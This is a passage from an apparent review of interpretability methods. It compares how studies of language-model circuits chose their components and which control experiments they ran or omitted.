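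Jiang shows how much repeated removal can change a conclusion. Deleting one direction from a layer left a variable readable in other directions. In the pretrained model Mamba, this deletion lowered accuracy on one task by only 0.02%, which would normally suggest that the model did not use the variable. Jiang then deleted one direction after another until a linear classifier could no longer read the variable. The two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, but lost less than 3% when the same number of random directions was deleted.

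### The controls that the main studies ran

A study needs different controls depending on how it chose its subnetworks:

| Study | Basis for choosing components | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Barez | Gradients of the right answer's score, then the best of ten circuits | Random circuits, including the best of ten; circuits from other versions of the prompt; removal |
| Kervadec and colleagues | Sizes of vectors in the full model | Random attention connections; removal |
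| Hochman and colleagues | Whether the model still gives the answer | A second search for later layers; other replacement values; replacing the finished vector |
| Westerhoff and colleagues | Whether the written answer is right | One fixed path for all questions; predicting paths for new questions |
| Dong and colleagues | Activations on the prompt | Neurons chosen from other prompts |
| *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* | Gradient-based scores for the right answer | Removal of random sets; new examples; other tasks' circuits; a second scoring method |

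The missing controls are the same search on an untrained model and a search deliberately targeting a wrong answer. Kervadec and colleagues need the second control less because their search doesn't target an answer. It would be most useful for Hochman and colleagues, who don't measure how often their search could produce an unrelated answer. Their replacement activations do favour another person's answer, which makes the right one harder to reach by accident.
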